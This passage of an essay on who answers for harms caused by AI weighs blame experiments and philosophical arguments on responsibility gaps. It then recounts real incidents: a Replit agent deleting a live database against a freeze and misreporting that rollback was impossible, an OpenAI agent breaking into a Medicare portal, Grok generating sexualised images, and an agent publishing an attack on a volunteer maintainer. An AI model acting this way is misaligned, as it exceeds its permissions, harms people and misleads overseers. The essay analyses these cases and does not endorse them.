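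Dr. A.I.'s average responsibility rating was 50 when the text described it as an agent and 49 when the text described it as an instrument. The researchers found an effect only after taking the students' experience with AI into account. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the text described it as an agent (p = 0.032), but experienced students did not. In the statistical model, the agent wording also lowered the company's responsibility, although the company's raw average was slightly higher with that wording (72 against 69). This result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

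Other features of the study make it hard to generalise. Both versions mentioned that families were preparing to sue the company, which may have reminded the students who is usually held responsible in such cases. The AI's average rating of about 50 also misrepresents what the students thought, because their ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100. Many thought Dr. A.I. was either not responsible at all or completely responsible.

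Experience made a larger difference than wording. The quarter of students with the least experience of AI gave it an average of 60, and the quarter with the most gave it 34. This could mean that knowing more about AI makes people less inclined to blame it, or that people who like technology use it more and forgive it more.

The machine's manner of speaking may matter little as well. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study of drivers with an AI assistant, in which warning the driver in words or through touch made no difference. People do respond to the machine's part in the decision. In a study by Furlough and colleagues, cited in *Who is responsible?*, participants blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed the surroundings, and a robot with autonomy almost as much as a human. The rating for Carro and Lagnado's hacking AI rose from 47 to 74 when the AI chose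 the method, while a change of grammar had no effect near that size.

A developer probably can't get people to see a system as a mere tool by changing how it describes the system publicly. People will tend to blame the system for its decisions if it chooses how to do things.

### What a blame rating measures

Even a blame rating as high as 74 out of 100 may not reflect resentment, because people use "blame" for causes as well as for wrongdoers. Someone asked how much blame a brake failure deserves for a crash could sensibly answer 90 and feel nothing toward the brakes.

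Carro and Lagnado's participants distinguished between causation and blame. When the AI only followed orders, they rated it 62 as a cause and 47 for blame, while they rated the human who gave the orders 82 and 87. So they made some allowance for the AI's position beyond its causal role. But people can make such an allowance without emotion, as insurance assessors routinely do.

In the study of AI assistants for drivers, people insisted that the assistants were just tools but also rated them partly responsible for how the journey turned out, which they did not do for an instrument without AI. According to PsyPost's *held responsible yet mere tools study reveals paradoxical views on ai assistants*, people assigned the assistants more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones. If the ratings expressed reactive attitudes, these people were more ready to be grateful to a tool than to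 resent it. It seems more likely that people give credit more easily when nobody has been hurt, as one of the researchers, Louis Longin, suggested.

Lima and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss, because wanting to punish something is closer to resentment than giving it a numerical rating. Yet their participants did not think the machine had a mind capable of ill will toward them. They may have felt anger that they would not have defended if asked, or "punish the AI" may have been their way of saying that somebody should do something.

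People who read vignettes also have no part in the story, so at most they can be indignant on behalf of fictional strangers. The students in Kahn's 2012 study had lost a real $20 to a robot that stood in front of them and would not back down. For this reason the study, though it had only 40 participants, is still some of the best evidence that people can sincerely hold a machine to account. But the students gave their answers in an interview in which a researcher had invited them to think about accountability.

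A better test would compare the effects of an excuse and a remedy. Suppose a chatbot's mistake costs people a small sum. Some then learn that another user had fed the chatbot false information, but get no money back. Others get a refund but no explanation. Resentment should fade after a good excuse, even without a refund, while frustration should fade after the refund. Researchers could look for the same pattern in existing chat logs by comparing what angry users write after the chatbot explains its mistake with what they write after it gives the right answer without explaining.

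## Arguments about responsibility gaps

When people rate how much blame a machine deserves, they reveal whom they are inclined to blame, but those inclinations may be mistaken. Some philosophers think that when an AI system causes harm, there may be nobody we could justifiably hold responsible, however much we want to. They call this a responsibility gap.

The invented court decision could do more damage if a lawyer relied on it. Suppose the tenant hires a lawyer, who asks a chatbot for cases about landlords and stairs and gets the same list of three. She copies all three into a court filing without looking them up. Her argument rests mainly on the third, which doesn't exist, and her client loses. The lawyer, her firm and the company that developed the model could all be blamed, and so could the model if it is an appropriate target for blame.

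### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with how we divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The user is responsible for what a machine does when it works as the manufacturer said it would, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. For example, a person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode and the user could not have controlled it.

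A machine that keeps learning while people use it doesn't fit this division. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office block leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this wait, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The system wasn't defective either, since anything that learns by trial and error will make some errors.

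Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. As Oimann and Tollon (2025) explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he thinks such a weapon could have enough autonomy to clear its programmers and commanders of responsibility, but not enough to be responsible itself. Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. Someone is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
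2. The makers of a learning system cannot control or foresee what it does in a particular case.
3. Its users can't either.
4. The system itself cannot be responsible.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So when a learning system causes harm, nobody may be responsible.

Sparrow concludes that we may have to do without such weapons. Matthias thinks we can't do without learning machines, and wants us to find a way to deal with the gap morally and legally.

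Someone who takes the participant attitude toward the machine will question the premise that it cannot be responsible. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* disputes that premise, while Keshet defends it for language models. The objective attitude fits the premise but doesn't prove it, since a manager can take that attitude toward staff who are responsible for their actions. Neither attitude toward the machine settles the premises about makers and users, which depend on what those people could control and foresee. If a company describes its model as a product to be managed but says that nobody could have managed it, that inability is a reason not to release the model.

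The premises about makers and users are the weakest part of the argument, because they require control over the particular outcome. We often hold people responsible for a risk without expecting them to predict the result. A restaurant that leaves chicken out overnight is responsible even though it doesn't know which customer will fall ill. Johannes Himmelreich, whom Oimann and Tollon discuss, argues similarly that a commander who cannot control the harm an autonomous weapon does may still control the risk of it. Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but dismisses it because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. He does allow in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings.

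Developers know that language models invent citations, but not which ones a model will invent or for whom. Unlike the lift, a typical chatbot runs on weights that stay the same while people use it, so the developer can test the same version the lawyer will use. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) still finds a gap, partly because nobody can explain why a model chose a particular token and partly because so many people are involved. Researchers, designers, providers, regulators and users can all blame the system's complexity and each other. But this may only mean that several of them share the responsibility.

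The lawyer's case isn't a responsibility gap even on Matthias's terms. He considers requiring a human expert to verify everything a machine produces, but rejects this for a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images because it is meant for rural areas with no senior pathologist. The lawyer is an expert herself, and although she could not control what the chatbot wrote, she controlled what went into the filing and could have looked up the case in a few minutes. A tenant who went to court without a lawyer or access to a legal database would be much closer to Matthias's rural patient.

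### Wanting someone to punish

A 2016 paper by John Danaher introduced the term "retribution gap" for a desire to punish that has no suitable target. Danaher thinks the desire is innate, so wider use of AI would frustrate it more often. The desire could persist even if someone accepted responsibility and paid for the damage.

People may satisfy the desire for retribution by punishing someone who doesn't deserve it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a three-country experiment on autonomous weapons, found that people were willing to hold the humans overseeing AI systems responsible for harm the systems caused. Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps can call this scapegoating, while those who don't can say that ordinary people are right. We can't determine from the ratings alone which view is correct.

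Steven Kraaijeveld replies to Danaher that our retributive intuitions are a poor guide to who deserves blame, and that we can learn to control them. He seems right on the first point, but courts and companies would still have to deal with people who have not learned to control those intuitions. The lawyer's client can fairly blame the lawyer, who was careless. The retribution gap matters more when everyone took care.

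### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon think much of the debate about gaps repeats an older disagreement over the reactive attitudes. On one view, whether someone is responsible depends on facts about them, such as how much control they had, and resentment is at best a good way of detecting those facts. On the other view, which many philosophers find in Strawson, our practice of holding people responsible is what makes them responsible. Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by these views:

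| | Gaps can exist | Gaps don't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Being responsible comes first | Sparrow, Heather Roff | Danaher (who accepts only a retribution gap), Kraaijeveld, Himmelreich |
| Holding responsible comes first | Nobody they found | Daniel Tigard, Mark Coeckelbergh |

If responsibility requires control, there can be a responsibility gap, because we might examine the lawyer, the firm and the developer in turn and find that none of them had enough control. If responsibility comes from our practices, there can't be a gap, because those practices have no independent standard to fall short of. When someone treads on my hand by accident, Strawson thinks there was nothing to resent, not that some responsibility has gone missing.

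The view that puts our practices first also has a problem, because toddlers would not become responsible if most people began to blame them. Defenders therefore add that the blame must be fitting. But the obvious reason blaming a toddler is unfitting is that toddlers lack certain capacities, which is what the other side already argued. Oimann and Tollon point out that evidence of people blaming robots is most threatening to someone like Tigard, who has to explain why this practice doesn't make robots responsible.

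Oimann and Tollon classify authors partly by their vocabulary, such as frequent use of "control" or "autonomy", which can sort them too neatly. Matthias, who isn't among the seven, would be hard to classify this way. Citing Strawson, he defines a responsible person partly as one who is rightly subject to attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and then makes control the test of whether those attitudes are right.

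### Denying that there is a gap

Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because responsibility is a collection of flexible practices and resentment is only one of them. When we cannot hold anyone accountable for a harm, we may still be able to demand an explanation or criticise the judgement behind it. He also thinks many of the standard examples, such as the lift, are better understood as accidents.

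Tigard concedes that AI can disturb our usual ways of holding one another responsible, and that sometimes nobody is to blame. If the lawyer had checked the case carefully and been misled anyway, her client could, on Tigard's view, ask the developer and the firm to explain what happened and change how they work, and then treat the rest as bad luck.

People often dispute whether something was an accident, and a developer clearly benefits from calling it one. We have to find out what the developer knew and could have done before we can call a chatbot's invented legal case bad luck. Flexible responsibility practices can also adapt badly. Law firms might get used to dismissing the most junior person named on a filing, regardless of who decided to rely on the chatbot. The firms would then always have someone to hold responsible, and Tigard would need a standard of fairness to explain what was wrong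 with the practice.

### Many people who have to answer

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm from AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. The argument begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the child's parents have a right to demand an answer, even if all the driver can say is that he did his best and could not have prevented it.

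Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, whether or not they were at fault. The reasoning comes from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason for doing something doesn't disappear when we fail to do it. If we had reason to take the children to the beach today and didn't, we have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Likewise, the driver's obligation to avoid collisions gives him reason, after a collision, to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family.

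Many people involved with an AI system meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has written software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, the tyres cannot grip at the higher speed, and the car crashes. Neither Carol's software nor Dan's tyres would have caused the crash alone.

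Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash. Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman, who says that responsibility, unlike a pie, doesn't get divided into smaller shares when more people are involved. Someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. A bigger contribution may strengthen the obligation to answer, or be a reason to ask that person first. But if Carol had written only a faulty backup system that never ran, she would not have to answer for the crash at all.

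In the filing example, the lawyer, the firm and the developer all contributed to the loss and should have guarded against something like it, so each owes the client an answer. The lawyer's answer will show that she didn't check the case, and the client can then reasonably blame her.

Kiener accepts that there may be nobody to blame, and those who argue that responsibility gaps exist can say that this was their point. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is needed as well as absent, since nobody complains that no human is responsible for the movements of the planets. If everyone who owes an answer gives one, it is unclear why blame would still be needed. This is a good reply when nobody was at fault, but it depends on people giving honest answers, and a company can easily send every injured customer the same sympathetic letter instead.

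Kiener also admits that nobody has time to question every engineer, tester, regulator and user, and that singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The proposed remedy is for someone to volunteer, which makes it fair to hold that person answerable. But the people with the most to lose have the least reason to volunteer, and they may have the power to make a junior colleague do it.

### Gaps in control

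Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but we cannot blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so blame cannot be fitting when there is no one we can blame.

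This refutes the view that blame is fitting even though there is nobody to blame, but not the numbered argument's conclusion, which is only that nobody is responsible. Someone could accept that conclusion and add that it is bad for a powerful technology to cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why gaps seem more common than they are. People forget that a terrible event may be nobody's fault, and they overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we can blame him for getting into the car, just as we can blame a saboteur who cut a car's brakes. Similarly, those who design, test and regulate an AI system may be indirectly to blame for what it does much later. Finally, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks disagree with Sparrow's comparison of an autonomous weapon to a human soldier, who would face a war crimes charge for doing the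 same thing. They think a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is better compared to a young child, and we don't look for missing blame when a young child does damage.

They recommend that we worry about control gaps instead. An artificial agent has a control gap when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should imitate, so that it exposes people to unacceptable risks. An agent can have a control gap before anyone is hurt. For example, a chatbot that often invents legal cases has one even if lawyers have caught every fake one so far.

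The people who create and regulate such a system have a duty to close the gap, which they can do in four ways. They can make the system a moral agent, design it so that people can understand and steer it, add safety barriers such as the citation checker, or restrict how people use it, for example by requiring lawyers to certify that they have read every case they cite. Only the first would make it sensible to take the participant attitude toward the system, and the other three are ways of managing it.

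Like Tigard and Kiener, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that some harms are nobody's fault. Their account also needs a standard of acceptable risk, and it isn't obvious what that should be for a chatbot that invents one case in a thousand. They say that a control gap results from a failure by the people behind the system, but a new kind of fault might surprise even a very careful developer. If the risk was unacceptable and nobody could have known about it, the case closely resembles the one that worried Matthias.

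In a later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp divides the concept into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Peter Königs, whom Oimann and Tollon mention, likewise thinks the real difficulty is often finding out how responsible each person is. The client would face this difficulty, since the developer's test results and instructions to raters may never become public.

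### When victims cannot make sense of a harm

Knowing who was responsible for an injury may not be enough for the victim. In *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, Rebera (2024) argues that people make sense of an injury partly by adjusting their reactive attitudes as they learn more about the other person's motives and character. If I learn that the man who trod on my hand was trying to help me, I give up my resentment, and doing so is part of understanding what happened. Rebera thinks AI can disrupt this process and so cause a second harm, hermeneutic harm, in which the victim cannot make sense of the first. This can happen whether or not responsibility gaps exist.

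The client is angry with the lawyer, then learns that a chatbot made up the case and apologised when the lawyer complained. The apology suggests the chatbot did something wrong, but a friend says there is nobody there to be angry with. The people who trained the model have never heard of the client or the stairs. The client may be certain the lawyer should have checked and still not know what to feel about the rest of what happened.

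*Hidden risks*, a paper on the same kind of harm, adds that it can occur without a badly designed system, biased data or misuse, and that technical explanations of a system's output can't fully prevent it. If an engineer explains that the model produces probable text, the client learns why the case appeared, but this may not help them come to terms with losing. *Find the Gap* suggests one reason the model can't help either. Indignation and remorse normally drive the exchange between victim and wrongdoer, and on this account AI systems don't have such emotions or respond to them in others.

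These philosophical arguments rely on examples and don't establish how often victims suffer in this way. People do come to terms with storms and illnesses, which have no motives, and a client who took a wholly objective attitude to the chatbot might get over the invented case similarly. This is probably harder with a product that talks and apologises like a person. *After Harm* criticises scholars and lawmakers for concentrating on preventing harm and paying comparatively little attention to people algorithms have already harmed. Meeting someone from the firm who explained what went wrong and listened might do the client more good than another safeguard, and Kiener would say that the client has a right to such a meeting.

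### Promises and statements made to one person

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that chatbots create a special kind of gap because they seem to make promises and statements. These are speech acts, things we do by speaking, and they normally commit the speaker to a particular listener. If I promise to mow your lawn and don't, you in particular can complain, whereas anyone may demand that somebody answer for a self-driving car injuring a pedestrian. If a chatbot tells the lawyer that a case exists and it doesn't, she seems entitled to complain, but it is unclear who has wronged her.

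The usual solution, proposed by Philip Nickel and others, is that the company or its engineers speak through the chatbot. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If you order chocolate from Amazon through Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that takes a year to learn its owner's habits. You ask it to turn on the oven at six, it agrees, and you come home to cold food. Amazon can say that the product is working as advertised and is still learning. So the company hasn't broken a promise, and the machine doesn't seem capable of owing you anything.

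Löhr thinks Tigard cannot dismiss this as an accident. Unlike a car crash, a promise cannot be described without saying that someone is bound by it. So either we extend our idea of responsibility to some chatbots, or we accept that they don't really speak and that we have no words for what they do. Löhr finds the first option more attractive.

The company may still be responsible for a statement it didn't control. A railway that publishes a timetable written by a program still owes its passengers the right times, even though nobody at the railway chose each one. The company also can't excuse the lawyer's chatbot as still learning, because its weights don't change as she uses it. And we may already have the words to describe what the chatbot does. Some philosophers treat a conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, in which it promises things only in the sense that an actor on stage does.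 Extending responsibility to the chatbot would give the lawyer someone to complain to, but it probably wouldn't help her much otherwise.

Even if Löhr is right, the gap affects the lawyer, not her client. The chatbot made its statement to her. She then told the court that the case existed, and she had promised her client competent work. Those commitments are her own, whatever we decide about the chatbot's. Only a tenant who had asked the chatbot directly could complain that it had broken a commitment to them.

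### Who answers for the lost case

The philosophers largely agree about the careless lawyer but disagree more if everyone was careful. Suppose the lawyer looked up the third case and found it in a respected database, because a convincing fake had fooled the publisher despite sensible precautions. Her firm required such checks, and the developer had made invented cases very rare and warned users about them. The table applies each position to both versions.

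| Position | The lawyer didn't check | Everyone took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | The lawyer is responsible, because she controlled the filing | Nobody is responsible |
| Tigard | The lawyer is accountable | It was probably an accident, though the client may ask for explanations |
| Kiener | The lawyer, firm and developer must all answer, and the lawyer is to blame | They must all still answer, but nobody is to blame |
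| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | The lawyer is to blame, and the firm or developer may be indirectly | Nobody is to blame if the remaining risk was acceptable |

In the careful version, all four would probably excuse everyone from blame, but they would still disagree about what the client can demand and whether the absence of blame is a problem. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap isn't necessarily a problem. Society already shares the cost of some accidents through insurance and taxes, as Matthias notes, so the client could receive compensation even if nobody deserved blame.

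If someone was careless, we can't work out who it was just by agreeing to take the objective attitude toward the model. The lawyer can say that the developer sold her a faulty tool. The developer can say that she misused a sound one, and the firm can say that it told its staff to check everything. All of them can add that the model is only a machine. To decide between them, we need to know more about what they did. If the developer advertised the chatbot as a legal research service with verified citations, the lawyer had more reason to trust it. If the firm gave her forty filings a week and no database subscription, it made careful work nearly impossible. Facts like these show how much regard each of them had for the client.

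Blaming the model wouldn't excuse any of them either, even if it had really lied and were a fit target of blame. A junior lawyer who makes up a case is fully to blame for it, and so is the partner who signs the filing without reading it. Experiments suggest that people sometimes blame humans less when they can also blame a machine, but the fact that people react this way doesn't justify excusing anyone.

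Being deceived excuses someone only if they had reason to trust the deceiver. If the lawyer knew that chatbots make up cases, she would still have to explain why she left the third case in her draft, even though the model's lie would explain how it got there.

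## Public incidents and rulings: who was blamed and who answered

A Canadian tribunal has ruled on a real dispute, much like the one between the lawyer and her client, in which a customer lost money by believing a chatbot. Four later incidents involved a software founder, a social network, a volunteer programmer and a prime minister. In each, people could direct their complaints at the system, the people behind it, or both.

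### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare after travelling, but staff later said the airline did not allow this. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* puts Moffatt's claim at $880, the difference between the two fares.

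According to Business Law Today, the airline refused the refund but admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline's representative said that the chatbot had also linked to the page with the correct rule, and that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. This is an ordinary example of the objective attitude, because Moffatt's complaint was against the airline and neither side treated the chatbot as something to reproach.

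Moffatt then went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member wrote that the airline "in effect" suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". This was the member's reading of the argument, though people often retell it as if Air Canada had declared its chatbot a person. The decision, quoted by Sookman (2024), notes that the airline never explained why it thought it could not be liable. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been an employee, since companies are normally liable for what their staff tell customers at work.

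In February 2024, the tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Mondaq reports that the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 and thought customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The lawyer, unlike Moffatt, had a professional duty to check. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but this one shows that a court can decide who pays without deciding what the chatbot understood.

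### The Replit agent's confession

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software for its customers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, spent several days building a program with it. Tom's Hardware reports that he grew frustrated with unwanted changes and made-up data, nicknamed the agent "Replie", and had it write an email apologising. He thought the apology contained lies or half-truths, but he still enjoyed discussing ideas with the agent. On the ninth day, he discovered that it had deleted a live company database during a freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything.

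Lemkin asked the agent whether it had really done this without permission. It replied that it had "panicked" (SFist, 2025) and had ignored an instruction to show him all changes first. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* also quotes it as saying, "I violated your explicit trust and instructions". An employee who wrote this would be accepting blame but also asking for some allowance, because we tend to say that someone who panicked wasn't himself.

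We have little reason to believe the panic was real, because a model can explain its own mistake fluently and contritely and still be wrong. Brinsa's *Confession Is Not a Bug Fix* describes an experiment from October 2025 in which Anthropic's researchers forced the out-of-place word "bread" into one of Claude's answers. When they asked about it, the model typically apologised and called it an accident. They then planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal activity and asked again. This time the model accepted the word as intentional and gave a reason for it.

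The Replit agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database by rolling back the changes. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. If he had trusted the agent because it sounded so sorry, he might have given up on data he could still get back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly within days that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV called his reply an apology and reported that he promised a refund and an investigation. The company also began separating customers' development databases from their live ones, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures manage the agent, and the separation is meant to protect customers even if the agent ignores instructions.

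Lemkin treated the agent much like an unreliable colleague, questioning it, nicknaming it and demanding an apology. But he also held the company responsible and complained to it in public. When he wrote that he would never trust Replit again, he could have meant the company or its agent, since they share a name, and he may not have distinguished between them.

### Grok's two statements

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress real women and children in photographs or pose them sexually. Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI makes, posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report estimates of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

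One sexualized image generated by Grok showed two girls who looked between 12 and 16. A post from Grok's account said "I deeply regret" the incident, called it a failure in safeguards, and said xAI was reviewing it. NewsNation's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* presents the post as an apology in its headline, though the article mentions that a user had asked for one. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) names Reuters, Newsweek and CNBC among the outlets with similar headlines, and argues that Grok cannot apologise because it only generates text in response to prompts.

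Grok's remorseful post came from a request for a "heartfelt apology note", and a different prompt got the opposite result. Orland (2026), in *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*, quotes a post that dismissed the complaints with "It's just pixels" after a user asked Grok for a "defiant non-apology". Orland observes that we would call a person who posted both within a day disingenuous at best. Strawson thinks a request for forgiveness must repudiate the attitude behind the offence. Grok's apology didn't do this, because the next user could have it say the reverse.

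This conclusion doesn't depend on whether any AI system could ever apologise. Techdirt's broader argument would rule out an apology even from a model that stuck to it under pressure and changed its behaviour. The two posts are evidence about Grok in January 2026.

News coverage of the apology did some harm. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that the company itself said nothing for days. Orland notes that some reports repeated that Grok was fixing the problem, although neither X nor xAI had confirmed any fix. Readers could easily have concluded that the company had answered. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* accuses journalists of letting xAI avoid responsibility by pretending that the bot was responsible.

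That criticism is fair for the first few days, but xAI did not escape blame for long. By 6 January, governments around the world were condemning what had happened (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). When X responded officially, it tried to shift the blame to users, not to Grok. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X offered no apology and warned users that it could suspend them for such prompts. The users who asked for these images do deserve blame, but that doesn't excuse the company for building a tool that would produce them.

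Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that xAI made a technical fix in mid-January, stopping Grok's account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. The company had been able to manage Grok throughout, so the remorse in Grok's post was no substitute for a decision by xAI.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change that might make the library slightly faster. Shambaugh saw that it came from an AI agent and closed the request because, according to PC Gamer, the task was open only to human contributors. Willison (2026) reports that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

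People then replied to the agent itself. Some of these replies may have reflected the participant attitude, because the agent had made an accusation and could read an answer. But nobody knew who was running the agent, so replying to it was also the only way to reproach that person. A firm reply could also show the other contributors, who were reading the exchange, how the project expects people to behave.

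It wasn't certain that an agent had written the attack. Matt reports in *Misaligned PRs* that the agent later apologised, and mentions a worry that humans had begun to pose as bots. If a person had written the attack and signed it as a machine, resentment would have been fitting, and those who dismissed it as a malfunction would have been fooled.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared. On Kiener's view, the operator owes Shambaugh an answer whether or not they intended the post, and an anonymous explanation that leaves out those six days is at best a partial answer.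 No company could easily answer in the operator's place, since each had supplied only some of the text.

Shambaugh soon had a second complaint about invented text when the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed sentences to him that he had never written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or something similar for quotations and not checked them. He asked the publication for a correction and an explanation, and it admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. The case closely resembles the lawyer's filing, in that Shambaugh had a named publisher to complain to and his complaint had little to do with the chatbot that produced the quotes.

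### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The model was still internal to the company and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and messages released in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run instructions on the server without a password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

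OpenAI's security team searched records of past training and testing and had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the responsible agency. Staff there noticed the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes his "extreme concern" about the breach and his disappointment that the company took "way too long" to report it. His complaint about the delay is much closer to what Strawson meant by resentment. OpenAI's staff may not have foreseen what the agent would do, but they knew about the breach for about four weeks and chose when to report it, and to whom. According to Information Age's *Australia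 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese later called the incident "completely unacceptable" while accepting that its direct effects were minor, so his indignation, like the resentment in Strawson's example of the trodden hand, did not depend on the size of the injury.

OpenAI apologised in its own name. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admitted that its models had accessed the sites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and told a parliamentary inquiry, "I want to begin with an apology." Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, notes that Altman had declined to appear. People care who speaks for a company because sending someone senior shows how seriously it takes the complaint,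 whereas it would make little sense to care which copy of a model delivers an apology.

The exchange went roughly as Strawson would expect between people. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese described the company as constructive and open after its written apology. Kwon also offered excuses, telling the inquiry that the breach was accidental and that OpenAI had delayed to understand more of the facts, but he conceded that it should have given notice sooner. He promised prompt notification in future and closer monitoring during training. Services Australia had to secure the portal itself.

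Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A government review suggested a new offence for a company whose model "engages in harmful conduct" if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. That wording treats the model as the one that acts but holds the company criminally responsible. It isn't clear that the breach broke any existing Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

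### Whether blaming the system displaced human accountability

| Incident | Target of reproach | Who apologised | Who repaired or paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | The airline | The airline admitted "misleading words" | The airline, by order of the tribunal |
| Replit | The agent and the company | The agent, then the chief executive | The company promised a refund and changed its product |
| Grok | The chatbot, xAI and users | The chatbot, at a user's request | The company blocked such edits |
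| matplotlib | The agent | The agent | The operator gave an anonymous explanation |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI changed its procedures, and the agency secured the portal |

In the Replit, Grok and matplotlib cases, people used participant language toward the system. With Replit, we see no sign that this took pressure off the company. With Grok, it probably delayed pressure on xAI for a few days, mainly because reporters treated the chatbot's post as an account of what the company was doing. The person behind the matplotlib agent escaped most of the consequences by staying anonymous, which would have worked just as well if everyone had called the agent a tool. Air Canada tried to avoid liability even though no one had blamed its chatbot.

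Who answered seems to have depended more on whether a known company was involved and someone could put pressure on it. Moffatt had a tribunal, Lemkin had a large audience, and Albanese had a government, while the tenant with the invented court decision might have none of these.

We can't judge from five incidents how common displacement is, because successful displacement rarely makes the news. If a customer accepts a chatbot's apology and never writes to the company, there is no ruling, headline or inquiry. Even serious incidents can stay hidden. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and five famous cases are a poor guide to how those conversations went.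 A company could measure displacement directly by having its chatbot apologise to randomly chosen customers and only correct the error for others, then counting how many in each group complained to a human.

Published accounts are also unreliable on details. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written record, describes Lemkin's data loss as permanent, but Fortune reported that he recovered the data. Kwon's words, like the companies' documents, fit more than one attitude, since he may have felt remorse or followed legal advice.

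### Duties and fines under the EU AI Act

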